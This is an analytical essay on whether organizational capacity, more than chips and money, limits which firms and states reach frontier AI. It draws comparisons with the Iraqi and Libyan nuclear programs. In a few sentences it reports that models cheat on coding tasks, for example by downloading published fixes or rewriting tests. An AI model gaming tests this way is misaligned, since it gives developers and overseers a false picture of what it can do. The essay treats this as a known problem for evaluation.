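# Organizational capacity as a limit on which states and firms reach frontier AI

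## What it takes to build a frontier model, and what organizational capacity means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so the standard rises as models improve. A handful of companies in the United States and China build models at or near that level. Forecasts of who will join them usually start with chips, money and talent. Another view comes from research on nuclear weapons programs. Later programs tended to take longer than earlier ones, even though the science had become easier to obtain. On that view, many would-be builders lack the ability to run a large technical project.

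Higher spending on AI does not always bring better results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI (now part of SpaceX) 0.6 million. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, reported March 2026 ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek made up the rest of the top tier, which did not include Meta.

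Noise explains some of this puzzle. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap almost entirely, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. The order of the top four could change with another benchmark or in another month. But Meta probably had well over 1.5 times as much compute as xAI and still missed the list. Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, so many chips belong to owners who have no frontier model, though many of these owners never tried to build one.

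### The steps of a frontier project

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and adds the people who combine them. At each step of a project, a developer can buy some of what it needs but must organize the rest itself.

Building a frontier model starts with chips and electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a developer with money can still enter the field without owning a data center. Making the chips work as one machine is harder. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, spread over several buildings. Signals between buildings take about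 30 times as long as signals within one rack. Engineers therefore have to plan the training software and the network together, so that chips that constantly exchange data are close to each other and only data that can tolerate delay crosses between buildings.

A developer can buy data and pay people to label it, but preparing that data for training takes a large, organized production process. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of how a newly formed team trained a mid-sized model in three months. The team built six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, which turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 separate subsets. Mistakes in this work surface weeks later, in other parts of the project. When given the single word "deepseek", an early version of the model printed what looked like a secret access key, followed by the same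 block of configuration text repeated many times. The team traced this to badly cleaned files in its code collection, which it could do because it had kept track of what each stage did to each subset.

Small experiments take up much of a lab's computing budget, because nobody can afford to repeat the full-scale training run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical method: train a small model on an even mix of familiar data and data from a new source, then see what changes. A lab with enough money can run as many of these tests as it likes, but it also needs to know which results to believe. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each update, could change the findings, and it recommends very small learning rates for such tests. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute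 into intelligence*, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's research on scaling, puts knowing the limits of one's own evidence above other skills, and the people who decide on full-scale runs rely on it.

The main training run, or pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. It keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way. *Mycroft* (2025) collects some failure rates: one every 45 minutes at Microsoft, 419 interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3, and at least one a day at ByteDance. These rates don't rank the companies, because larger clusters fail more often. In the standard setup, one broken chip stops all the others. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart that takes 10, which leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. They rearranged the run so that only the group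 of chips with the fault drops out while the rest carry on. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%, so the same hardware does about 1.8 times as much training. The old method had lost only 3–5% of the time at 32,000 GPUs, so doing well at that scale was not enough to do well at 100,000.

Other faults are not the responsibility of any one team. The model in *No Second Run* consists of many specialist parts, of which only a few work on any given piece of text, and in some layers too much of the work went to too few of them. The problem appeared in the training metrics, but its cause was a change in the infrastructure code that interacted badly with the optimizer settings. The authors doubt that any single team could have found it alone. They ran two pilots before the main run and stopped both early. After the same amount of training, one trillion tokens (word pieces), the average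 score over 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Data and settings changed together, so the comparison cannot show which fix helped most.

That project was small by frontier standards. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 2 × 10²³ operations, several hundred times fewer than the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order. A frontier run presumably has more of these problems. But this was a new team, and it completed the project in three months, using a published model design and AI agents that searched its logs. It resolved five faults that crossed team boundaries in about a month, while such work can reportedly take many months. If agents can do this for every team, some of the coordination described here will become easier.

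Later training turns a text predictor into something useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at a task, teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Reinforcement learning can matter more than further pretraining. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A lab that spends its whole budget on pretraining can therefore end up with a less capable model than a lab that divides its budget better between pretraining and later training.

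The people in charge of the two stages also need to talk to each other. In *No Second Run*, one saved version of the model ranked sixth among nearby saved versions before a short round of further training and first after it. A manager looking only at the earlier scores, which had leveled off, might have stopped the run too soon.

Test results can also mislead a lab, because models learn to cheat. *No Second Run* lists ways in which a model can pass a coding task without solving it, such as downloading the published fix or rewriting the tests. A lab can buy benchmarks and hire testers, but it also needs their bad news to reach whoever decides on release. After release, the lab must pay to run the model for customers. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for running models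 for customers. Chips that are serving customers can't be used to train the next model, so someone has to decide how to divide them.

### Resources, capacity and the binding limit

Resources are the money, chips, electricity, data and individual specialists that an actor can buy or receive. Organizational capacity is the ability to turn those resources into a working result by planning, coordinating, checking and correcting a large technical project. An engineer who can spot a data fault is a resource, but the organization needs capacity to get her warning to the team that can fix the fault and to ensure that the team acts on it.

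The binding limit is the factor that would change the outcome most if it alone were relaxed. It is compute for a well-run lab that export controls cut off from good chips, but more likely organizational capacity for a rich ministry whose cluster stands idle half the time. The investor who interviewed Moskovitz remarks that anyone can buy more compute, which is true of a company with cash and a willing cloud provider but not of the lab under export controls. Because the binding limit can differ between actors and change over time, there may be no general answer to whether compute or capacity matters more.

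The claim that organizational capacity matters can mean that actors without it never reach the frontier, that they arrive late, or only that they pay more. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another. The jump from 44% to 80% useful training time affects speed and cost. A developer stuck at 44% can still finish by taking 1.8 times as long or by using more than 1.8 times as many chips, since extra chips bring extra failures. Showing that such a developer would never reach the frontier requires a further argument. One possible argument is that the frontier keeps moving, so a developer whose six-month run takes eleven months ends up with a model that would have been impressive five months earlier.

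It matters whether a forecast is about the moving frontier or a fixed level of capability, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, makes a fixed level easier to reach. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed for a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 3 in older work. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included, and a few that used compute inefficiently raise it. Even at the low end, a capability that took a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 × 10²⁴ a year later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, matched the cyber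 capabilities that closed models had six or seven months earlier. AI proliferation, the spread of a given level of AI capability to more states, firms or groups, can therefore happen quickly while the group at the frontier stays just as small.

Downloading such a model also skips nearly every step described above. An army or hospital that wants to use AI has to change its own routines, but it does not need to keep 100,000 GPUs synchronized. These are different skills, and an actor can be good at one and very bad at the other.

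### Compute times efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. What a developer gets out of those operations depends on how well it uses them, and a simple formula captures this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Suppose a rich developer trains with 4 × 10²⁶ operations at an efficiency of 1, and a poorer one has 10²⁶ operations and an efficiency of 4. Both have an effective compute, operations times efficiency, of 4 × 10²⁶, so their models should be about equally good. If each gets another 10²⁶ operations, the rich developer rises to 5 × 10²⁶ and the poorer one to 8 × 10²⁶. Because the two factors multiply, extra chips help a developer more if it uses them efficiently, and better methods help it more if it has many chips.

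Efficiency here covers only the operations that the chips carried out. A cluster that sits idle for half the day has a separate problem, because it carries out fewer operations. Bad organization can both lower efficiency and increase idle time.

The formula is only a rough guide, because a developer's efficiency is not one fixed number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Improvements also overlapped. The separate gains from one set of improvements multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. The experiments used tiny models, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. If the pattern does,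 some methods give their full benefit only to developers with a lot of compute, and the rich developer in the example could come out ahead instead of tying.

Anthropic may be a real case of the poorer, efficient developer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers, though McCandlish conceded that it cannot see their data. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the total includes later training, and a reply there adds that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

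### Measuring capacity apart from success

Organizational capacity is useful in a forecast only if it is measured separately from the success it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, an analyst can credit good organization whenever a lab with little money builds a great model and blame bad organization whenever a rich lab fails, which explains every result after the fact but doesn't help predict the next one.

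Organizational capacity is hard to measure. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) calculate a developer effect, the part of model performance that their regression assigns to the developer after accounting for compute and release date. The estimate is useful, but it comes from the benchmark scores themselves. They also think it may reflect good datasets and "teacher models" (stronger models whose outputs a developer trains on) as well as engineering excellence. A firm with ordinary management could therefore get a high developer effect by buying good datasets and copying from teacher models.

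Better measures of organizational capacity come from inside the project, before its result is known, such as the share of time a cluster spends on useful training, how long a team needs to trace a fault, and whether its small experiments correctly forecast the large run. Salpekar and colleagues planted about 1,500 faults in training jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. This figure does not depend on benchmark scores, and a developer can do well on it without reaching the top tier, as a real test of capacity must allow. Engineers at Meta did this work, for example, and Meta was still missing from the top tier in March 2026. Perhaps skill with clusters is a small part of capacity, or perhaps something else held Meta back. Few developers publish such figures, and those that do will tend to publish favorable ones.

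Winning resources is partly an organizational achievement. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors and customers presumably paid for that because the earlier models were good. Comparing organizations with equal compute therefore misses the effect of organizational capacity on how much compute they can get. Organizations can also rent compute from each other. SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data center according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. But if all money counts as proof of good organization, we can't identify the separate effect of money. The two effects are easiest to separate when an organization is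 funded before it has shown any results, either by a government or by a parent company with profits from another business.

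## Three explanations of why well-funded programs fail

Governments often fund nuclear weapons programs for years before seeing results. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts 17 countries that made a dedicated attempt to build a nuclear explosive. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when the book came out in 2012, after about 17 years on average. Yet most of these ten had run a research reactor for years before they began.

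Scholars disagree about why well-funded programs fail. Hymans blames leaders who interfere with their scientists. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programs, blames leaders who have no way to tell how their scientists' work is going. Other scholars point to skills that people learn only by practice, which can slow even a well-funded program with decent management.

### Leaders who interfere

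A bomb project needs large numbers of highly trained people who care about the work, think creatively and cooperate. Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that managers cannot get this simply by ordering people around. In a reply to critics in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Hymans names three conditions of good management, of which money can buy only the first: ample resources, scientists' and engineers' control over how they do their own work, and their emotional commitment to the project, which most likely comes from national pride.

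Where civil servants have little protection, every decision can become political, and officials learn to avoid attention. An impatient leader can then intervene freely in technical matters, and such leaders tend to rely on greed and fear to motivate staff. The staff stop feeling like professionals with their own standards and start blaming each other, and the work slows down. One Iraqi engineer thought a first working centrifuge would take two years, said one year because he was afraid, and was given 45 days. The expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

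If this is right, a leader who badly wants a bomb can delay it by pushing for it, and lukewarm leaders can succeed. France tested a bomb less than six years after deciding to build one, although several prime ministers tried to bury the decision. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the McAllister and colleagues roundtable, thinks Hymans dismisses political will too quickly. The speed of the American project, for instance, is hard to explain without the Second World War.

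Hymans traces the difference between meddling and restrained leaders to the type of state. A legal-rational state works through professional offices and rules that also constrain its leader. A neo-patrimonial state has formal offices too, but its leader governs through personal loyalty and arbitrary intervention. States can move along the spectrum between these two types. Hymans insists that "institutions are not destiny", since a skilled manager can shield scientists from a bad system, as General Nie Rongzhen did in Mao's China.

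Fuhrmann's main objection is that a state's type often doesn't match how it treats its scientists. Fuhrmann argues that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial, yet it had the second-fastest program in history. The United States had the fastest, but Britain, France, South Africa and Israel all score higher on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Hymans answers that a closer look resolves such cases, because Soviet communism was bureaucratic enough to be good at big science, and China's program did well when the more rule-bound faction in the party was dominant.

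That may be true, but a theory becomes hard to test if its author can reclassify a country after a closer look. Hymans concedes that the index is very crude and that other researchers would find it hard to replicate the judgments in the case studies. The claim that scientists work better when leaders respect their professional autonomy seems better supported than the claim about which states respect it. The first claim is also more useful for thinking about AI, because most frontier developers are companies, and a company can be run well or badly in either kind of state.

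### Leaders who cannot see failure

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, starts instead with personalist dictatorships, where one leader dominates decisions at the expense of party, army and state institutions. Weakening those institutions helps the leader stay in power, because nobody else has a base from which to resist. But a state uses the same institutions to "plan, execute, and review" a complicated project. Without them, the leader depends on what the scientists choose to report, and can believe a program is doing well when nothing works.

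The scientists also struggle, because they don't always know what their leader wants from them. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough within five years without specifying what it would be. In CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer mentions research that found personalist dictators are more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them.

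Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame weak institutions, but they disagree about how closely a dictator should supervise the scientists. Hymans's account implies that the dictator should leave them alone. Braut-Hegghammer argues that scientists ran these programs without interference most of the time, which was part of the problem, and that the dictator needed a reliable way to check on them.

Braut-Hegghammer writes that Saddam put his brutal son-in-law in charge of Iraq's program only after the scientists could no longer deny the delays. If so, some of the interference was a result of failure. Hymans makes a similar point against people who blame weak political will, arguing that leaders lose interest because their programs are going badly. Leaders likewise have little reason to intervene in a program that is ahead of schedule.

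Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the McAllister and colleagues roundtable, argues that autonomy is not enough because political leaders are generalists who cannot judge the experts they hire. They can pay scientists well, inspire them and stay out of their way, and still not know whether the work is good. Kampani therefore puts more weight on institutional vetting, in which people who understand the field check the work and separate good proposals from bad ones. Secret programs make vetting harder, because they sit outside the bodies that would normally do it.

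In an extreme case, Juan Perón chose the physicist Ronald Richter to head Argentina's nuclear program and announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón learned that the claim was false only when the rest of the world ridiculed it, and giving Richter more autonomy would not have helped.

Funders can vet a project without meddling in it, though. Before the United States committed to a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb, the science administrator Vannevar Bush had three committees of the National Academy of Sciences study whether one was feasible. He went back to President Roosevelt only after the third committee concluded that a bomb could be built within a reasonable time. Roosevelt did not have to judge the physics himself, and the committees left physicists to run their own laboratories. In practice the line is harder to draw, because a review that can stop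 a project will feel like interference to the people working on it.

### Know-how that takes time to learn

The third explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Unlike the first two, it can explain why competent, well-governed organizations also struggle with new technology. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store and copy. Even the physicists who invented the bomb underestimated how much tacit knowledge they would need. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the weapon would be too easy, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

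The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One explosion did not knock down the tower that held the device. The tests failed partly because Livermore wanted to use new materials and designs, so the comparison with Los Alamos is imperfect. But both laboratories worked for the same government, and Livermore's people were well trained, so it is hard to blame the failures on a dictator who interfered or one who couldn't see what was happening in the program.

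This kind of knowledge also takes a long time to build. Turning an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer takes about ten years, and the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would in an important sense "uninvent" the bomb, and later builders would have to reinvent much of it.

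Dennis is more cautious, arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge probably doesn't stop a determined state's program but makes it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Even with documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Its engineers had to work out for themselves many of the practices that the Americans had already developed.

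Absorptive capacity is an organization's ability to understand, adapt and use technology that comes from outside. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), which introduced the term, argues that this ability depends mostly on what the organization already knows. In one of its examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they understood what the concepts were for. Similarly, firms that do their own research make better use of other people's research.

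An organization's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' abilities. Someone has to notice a useful idea outside the firm, explain it to colleagues and get it to the team that can use it. The colleagues need enough background to follow the explanation, so one brilliant recruit may achieve little in a team that doesn't understand her. Employees also need to know who knows what. Because this capacity builds up gradually, a firm that doesn't invest in a field early may find it very hard to enter later.

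Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, places these obstacles in four successive stages. The possible AI equivalents in the last column of the table are not Montgomery's.

| Stage | What happens | What can limit it | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to a technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring, regulation | A developer cannot buy advanced chips |
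| Adoption | Users put it into production or widespread use | Tacit knowledge, complex technology, an unsuitable organizational environment, low absorptive capacity | The chips arrive, but engineers cannot keep a large training run going |
| Integration | Users change their existing systems to incorporate it | Complex systems, poor governance, no domestic manufacturing, weak motivation | A lab buys a better training method, but its data and testing teams carry on as before |
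| Stabilization | Other actors contain or reverse the spread | Norms, confidence-building, arms control, ways of showing that a use is civilian | Rivals agree on limits after a new developer succeeds |

The smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan shows how a technology can get through the first stage and still go wrong. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, which had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen certain materials or dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to use them. Montgomery cites an estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler centrifuges that countries developed themselves. The stolen design was clearly not a shortcut, though Pakistan might have been slow with the simpler machine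 too.

Khan then sold the technology to other countries, which ran into the same difficulties. Because his customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies could track the shipments and eventually shut the network down. Access to a foreign technology can therefore make a program slower and easier to detect.

### What each account predicts for AI

None of these theories is about frontier AI. Montgomery discusses AI only as a tool that could help or hinder nuclear programs. Any prediction from them about AI developers is an extrapolation and should be specific enough that evidence could disprove it.

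Hymans's account implies that, among AI developers with similar compute, those whose top leaders often overrule researchers on technical questions will lose more senior staff and release competitive models later. To test this, analysts would have to record these interventions before they know how the model turned out. If developers whose leaders often intervene kept up with the others over several generations of models, the account would not apply to frontier AI.

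Braut-Hegghammer's explanation centers on who reports to the leader. If it applies to AI, then when the team that builds a model is the only source of information about it, the model should do worse on outside tests than internal reports forecast, and failing projects should run longer before anyone stops them. The explanation would be wrong about AI if labs without independent evaluation forecast their results as accurately as labs that have it.

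If the tacit-knowledge account is right, a new developer with good chips, published methods and competent managers will still do badly on its first large runs and improve with practice. Hiring a team that has already trained a frontier model together should also help more than hiring equally talented people who have never worked together. The new team's three-month project in *No Second Run* counts somewhat against this account, but its model was far below the frontier, and a new team can include people with experience.

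Suppose a national AI lab has 100,000 good chips but no competitive model after two years, and the minister in charge promises to stop interfering. If Hymans is right, the lab should improve fairly soon, once the staff believe the promise. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, little will change until someone independent starts checking the work, and the minister may know even less than before. If the problem is tacit knowledge, the lab will improve slowly whatever the minister does, provided it keeps its people and continues to train models.

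### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI developers get feedback much faster than bomb builders. A nuclear program can go ten years without testing a weapon, while an AI lab can test every saved version of a model, and customers compare the finished product with its rivals. Faster feedback mainly weakens Braut-Hegghammer's account, because the head of an AI company can notice that customers are leaving without understanding machine learning. It also answers part of Kampani's worry, since customers do some of the vetting.

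However, the feedback is only as reliable as the tests, and models can pass tests by cheating. A lab also makes its most expensive decisions before it has a finished model to show anyone, so the feedback comes too late to inform them. A national lab whose only customer is the ministry that funds it could avoid comparison with foreign models for years.

AI firms also work less secretly than weapons programs. Frontier labs keep many of their methods secret, but outsiders can use their models and point out faults, which again weakens the argument about leaders who cannot see failure. Published research weakens the tacit-knowledge account less than one might expect, because papers carry explicit knowledge, which Livermore already had plenty of. Finished models weaken it more, because a copied set of model weights works without most of the know-how that produced it, whereas building a bomb from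 a stolen blueprint still requires that kind of know-how.

Staff can move between AI companies and take their skills with them. The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, spread this way in the 1930s. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but according to Dennis, builders elsewhere often failed until they hired someone who had worked with Lawrence. A rich newcomer to AI can also hire experienced people, which weakens the tacit-knowledge account, at least if the newcomer can attract a whole team. Cohen and Levinthal give reasons to expect less from hiring a few famous people.

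AI researchers' mobility affects Hymans's account in two ways. Researchers with other offers don't have to put up with an overbearing boss, so a company that wants to keep them has a reason to restrain its leader. If it doesn't, they can leave within weeks, and the damage comes faster than in a dictatorship where scientists stay and lose heart. This makes it less plausible that a meddling leader could keep a large, demoralized staff for decades. Hymans also thinks that appeals to greed backfire, but if good salaries keep AI researchers productive under a difficult boss, emotional commitment matters less than his theory requires.

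An AI company can also fail and try again. A weak model is embarrassing and expensive, but it rarely ends the company, and the engineers learn from it. Dennis expects a program without tacit knowledge to have early failures, higher costs and delays, and a developer with a patient owner can tolerate all three. Being able to retry therefore weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation of permanent failure. It weakens Hymans's explanation less, because a leader whose meddling caused the first failure may respond by meddling more.

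By contrast, all three explanations are stronger for AI because the frontier keeps moving. A country that takes 17 years to build a nuclear weapon still ends up with one, but problems that only delayed nuclear programs could keep an AI developer behind the frontier for as long as they last.

AI may also make tacit knowledge easier to transfer. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers have since built much of that skill into machines that laboratories can buy, as Dennis notes. Software for training AI models could develop in the same way. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites work in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from the behavior of experts. But *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that AI agents in large companies, like new employees, struggle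 more with undocumented practices than with the technical setup. Such tools will probably help more with established methods than with those at the frontier, which change constantly.

The AI developers most like the nuclear programs on which these theories are based are state labs with guaranteed funding, secret work, no outside customers and researchers who cannot easily leave. Private companies that compete with strong rivals to sell their models are the least like them. A company can resemble a state lab if its parent pays for everything and nobody outside uses its models, even in a country with excellent courts and civil servants.

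## Case histories of nuclear weapons programs

Researchers can now use archives and interviews with participants to reconstruct how several secret, state-funded nuclear programs worked. A comparative case study examines a few such programs closely and establishes the order of events in each. The order matters because several theories can explain the same failure. For example, if a program was behind schedule before its leader began to interfere, the interference cannot have caused that delay.

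Case studies are poor at showing how much each cause matters. Iraq and China differed in wealth, industry, enemies and leaders, so comparing their nuclear programs can't isolate the effect of management. In the McAllister and colleagues roundtable, Matthew Fuhrmann writes that Hymans's cases may persuade readers that management matters, but are less useful for showing how much it matters compared with other factors. Hymans agrees that researchers should measure this, but replies that most of the rival theories are not yet developed well enough to test.

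A researcher can learn more from a few cases by picking ones that seem likely to contradict the theory. Hymans studied China because its program succeeded under Mao Zedong, whose way of governing should have ruined it, and Yugoslavia because its program did poorly despite extensive help from foreign governments. The weakness of this approach is that the researcher who picks the cases usually also judges whether the theory explains them.

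### Iraq

Iraq's nuclear program did not lack money or staff. Hymans puts its cost at $1 billion over ten years. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the equipment and personnel were worth $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. They count about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The money paid for many large, well-equipped secret sites, which shocked the inspectors who found them after the Gulf War.

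CNAS (2012), an American think tank, quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of Iraq's early nuclear efforts as "directionless and disorganized". Saddam Hussein had jailed scientists and officials, and the country's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was under house arrest for objecting to a colleague's imprisonment. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was still building. Saddam then released Jafar and put him in charge of a dedicated weapons project. Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Some of the later delay therefore came from this route rather than from management.

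For the next six years, Saddam mostly left the scientists alone. In 1985 they promised him a breakthrough by 1990. The Page 99 Test (2016), a blog where authors comment on a single page of their book, reprints Braut-Hegghammer's account of how Jafar brought the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission a progress report in April 1987. The report was far more detailed than usual and concluded that the program would miss the deadline. The scientists had put most of their resources into one method of enriching uranium, the step that makes it usable in a bomb. Pilot trials were still unreliable, and the neglected alternatives had made little progress. One commissioner asked whether Saddam would hear about this, but after a discussion that lasted for hours, nobody told him.

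This meeting is the most direct support in the five cases for Braut-Hegghammer's theory that weak institutions leave a dictator unable to see failure. Everyone who knew about the failure had reason to fear punishment, and no independent body could discover it. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), she adds that Saddam realized he was not getting the full story but had no institution that could audit the scientists.

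The scientists first reorganized the program themselves. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency. This was a mistake, because Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, headed that agency, and Saddam responded by giving him the nuclear program.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer describe Kamil's years very differently. According to Hymans, Kamil set scientists against each other, made them repeat work colleagues had already done, and demanded new technical approaches when progress stalled, which made much of the earlier work useless. By 1991 the staff were exhausted, cynical and divided, and Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the program was beginning to make progress after the reorganization. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. He threatened to imprison anyone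 who deliberately caused delays, but never did.

Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the war that followed ended the program. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq would otherwise most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s, while Hymans thinks the program had already "crumbled from within". Nobody can settle this, but on both accounts Iraq was slow, and the disagreement is about whether bad management would have stopped it altogether. Hymans also writes that Iraq's equipment would probably have been enough for a bomb within a couple of years if the staff had been motivated and professional. Even if Braut-Hegghammer is right, a bomb in 1995 would have come 14 years after the Israeli attack, twice the average time for programs that began before 1970.

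The last months of Iraq's program slightly support Hymans's view. After the invasion of Kuwait, Kamil launched a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel that Iraq already owned, and it stalled badly before the war ended. That autumn he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of acquiring nuclear weapons. But a project rushed through just before a war is weak evidence of what Iraq could have done with five years of peace.

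In the roundtable, Gaurav Kampani argues that the timing of events counts against Hymans's account. Saddam left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs's (2013) review of Hymans's book, dates the start of Kamil's disruption to May 1987, a month after Jafar's bleak report. Kampani blames Jafar, who compartmentalized information, limited contact between the teams, and insisted on his own design over a proven alternative.

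Bad organization might have caused the early delays even if Kampani is right that political interference did not, because a chief scientist who stops teams from talking to each other is also an organizational problem. Kampani's objection therefore weakens Hymans's theory more than it does the general claim that organizational capacity matters.

Kampani also thinks Hymans ignores Iraq's weak industry and shortage of technical staff. If Davis and Kay's count is right, the shortage was probably more of experience than of people. Kampani then asks why the same regime succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. If Saddam's way of governing ruined big technical projects, those programs should also have failed.

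Iraq's missiles may have been easier to build than nuclear weapons, or demanded less from Iraqi industry. Saddam may also have cared about them more. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that he later intended to focus on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, though he may have preferred them because they had already worked. Hymans welcomes the suggestion to compare technologies as well as countries, but his reply does not explain why Iraq did better with missiles. Without such an explanation, Iraq's political system is at most part of the reason its nuclear program did so badly.

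### Libya

Libya spent enormous sums on nuclear equipment over three decades and never came close to a bomb. It bought all the items in the catalog of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network but could not "put them together and make them work", according to a 2005 US government report that Hymans quotes. After Muammar Gaddafi gave up the program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original crates.

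The reasons were often mundane. Braut-Hegghammer writes that technicians left some equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady voltage would break it. Other equipment broke, and nobody knew how to fix it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor because the staff could not filter its cooling water. The phones and photocopiers did not work.

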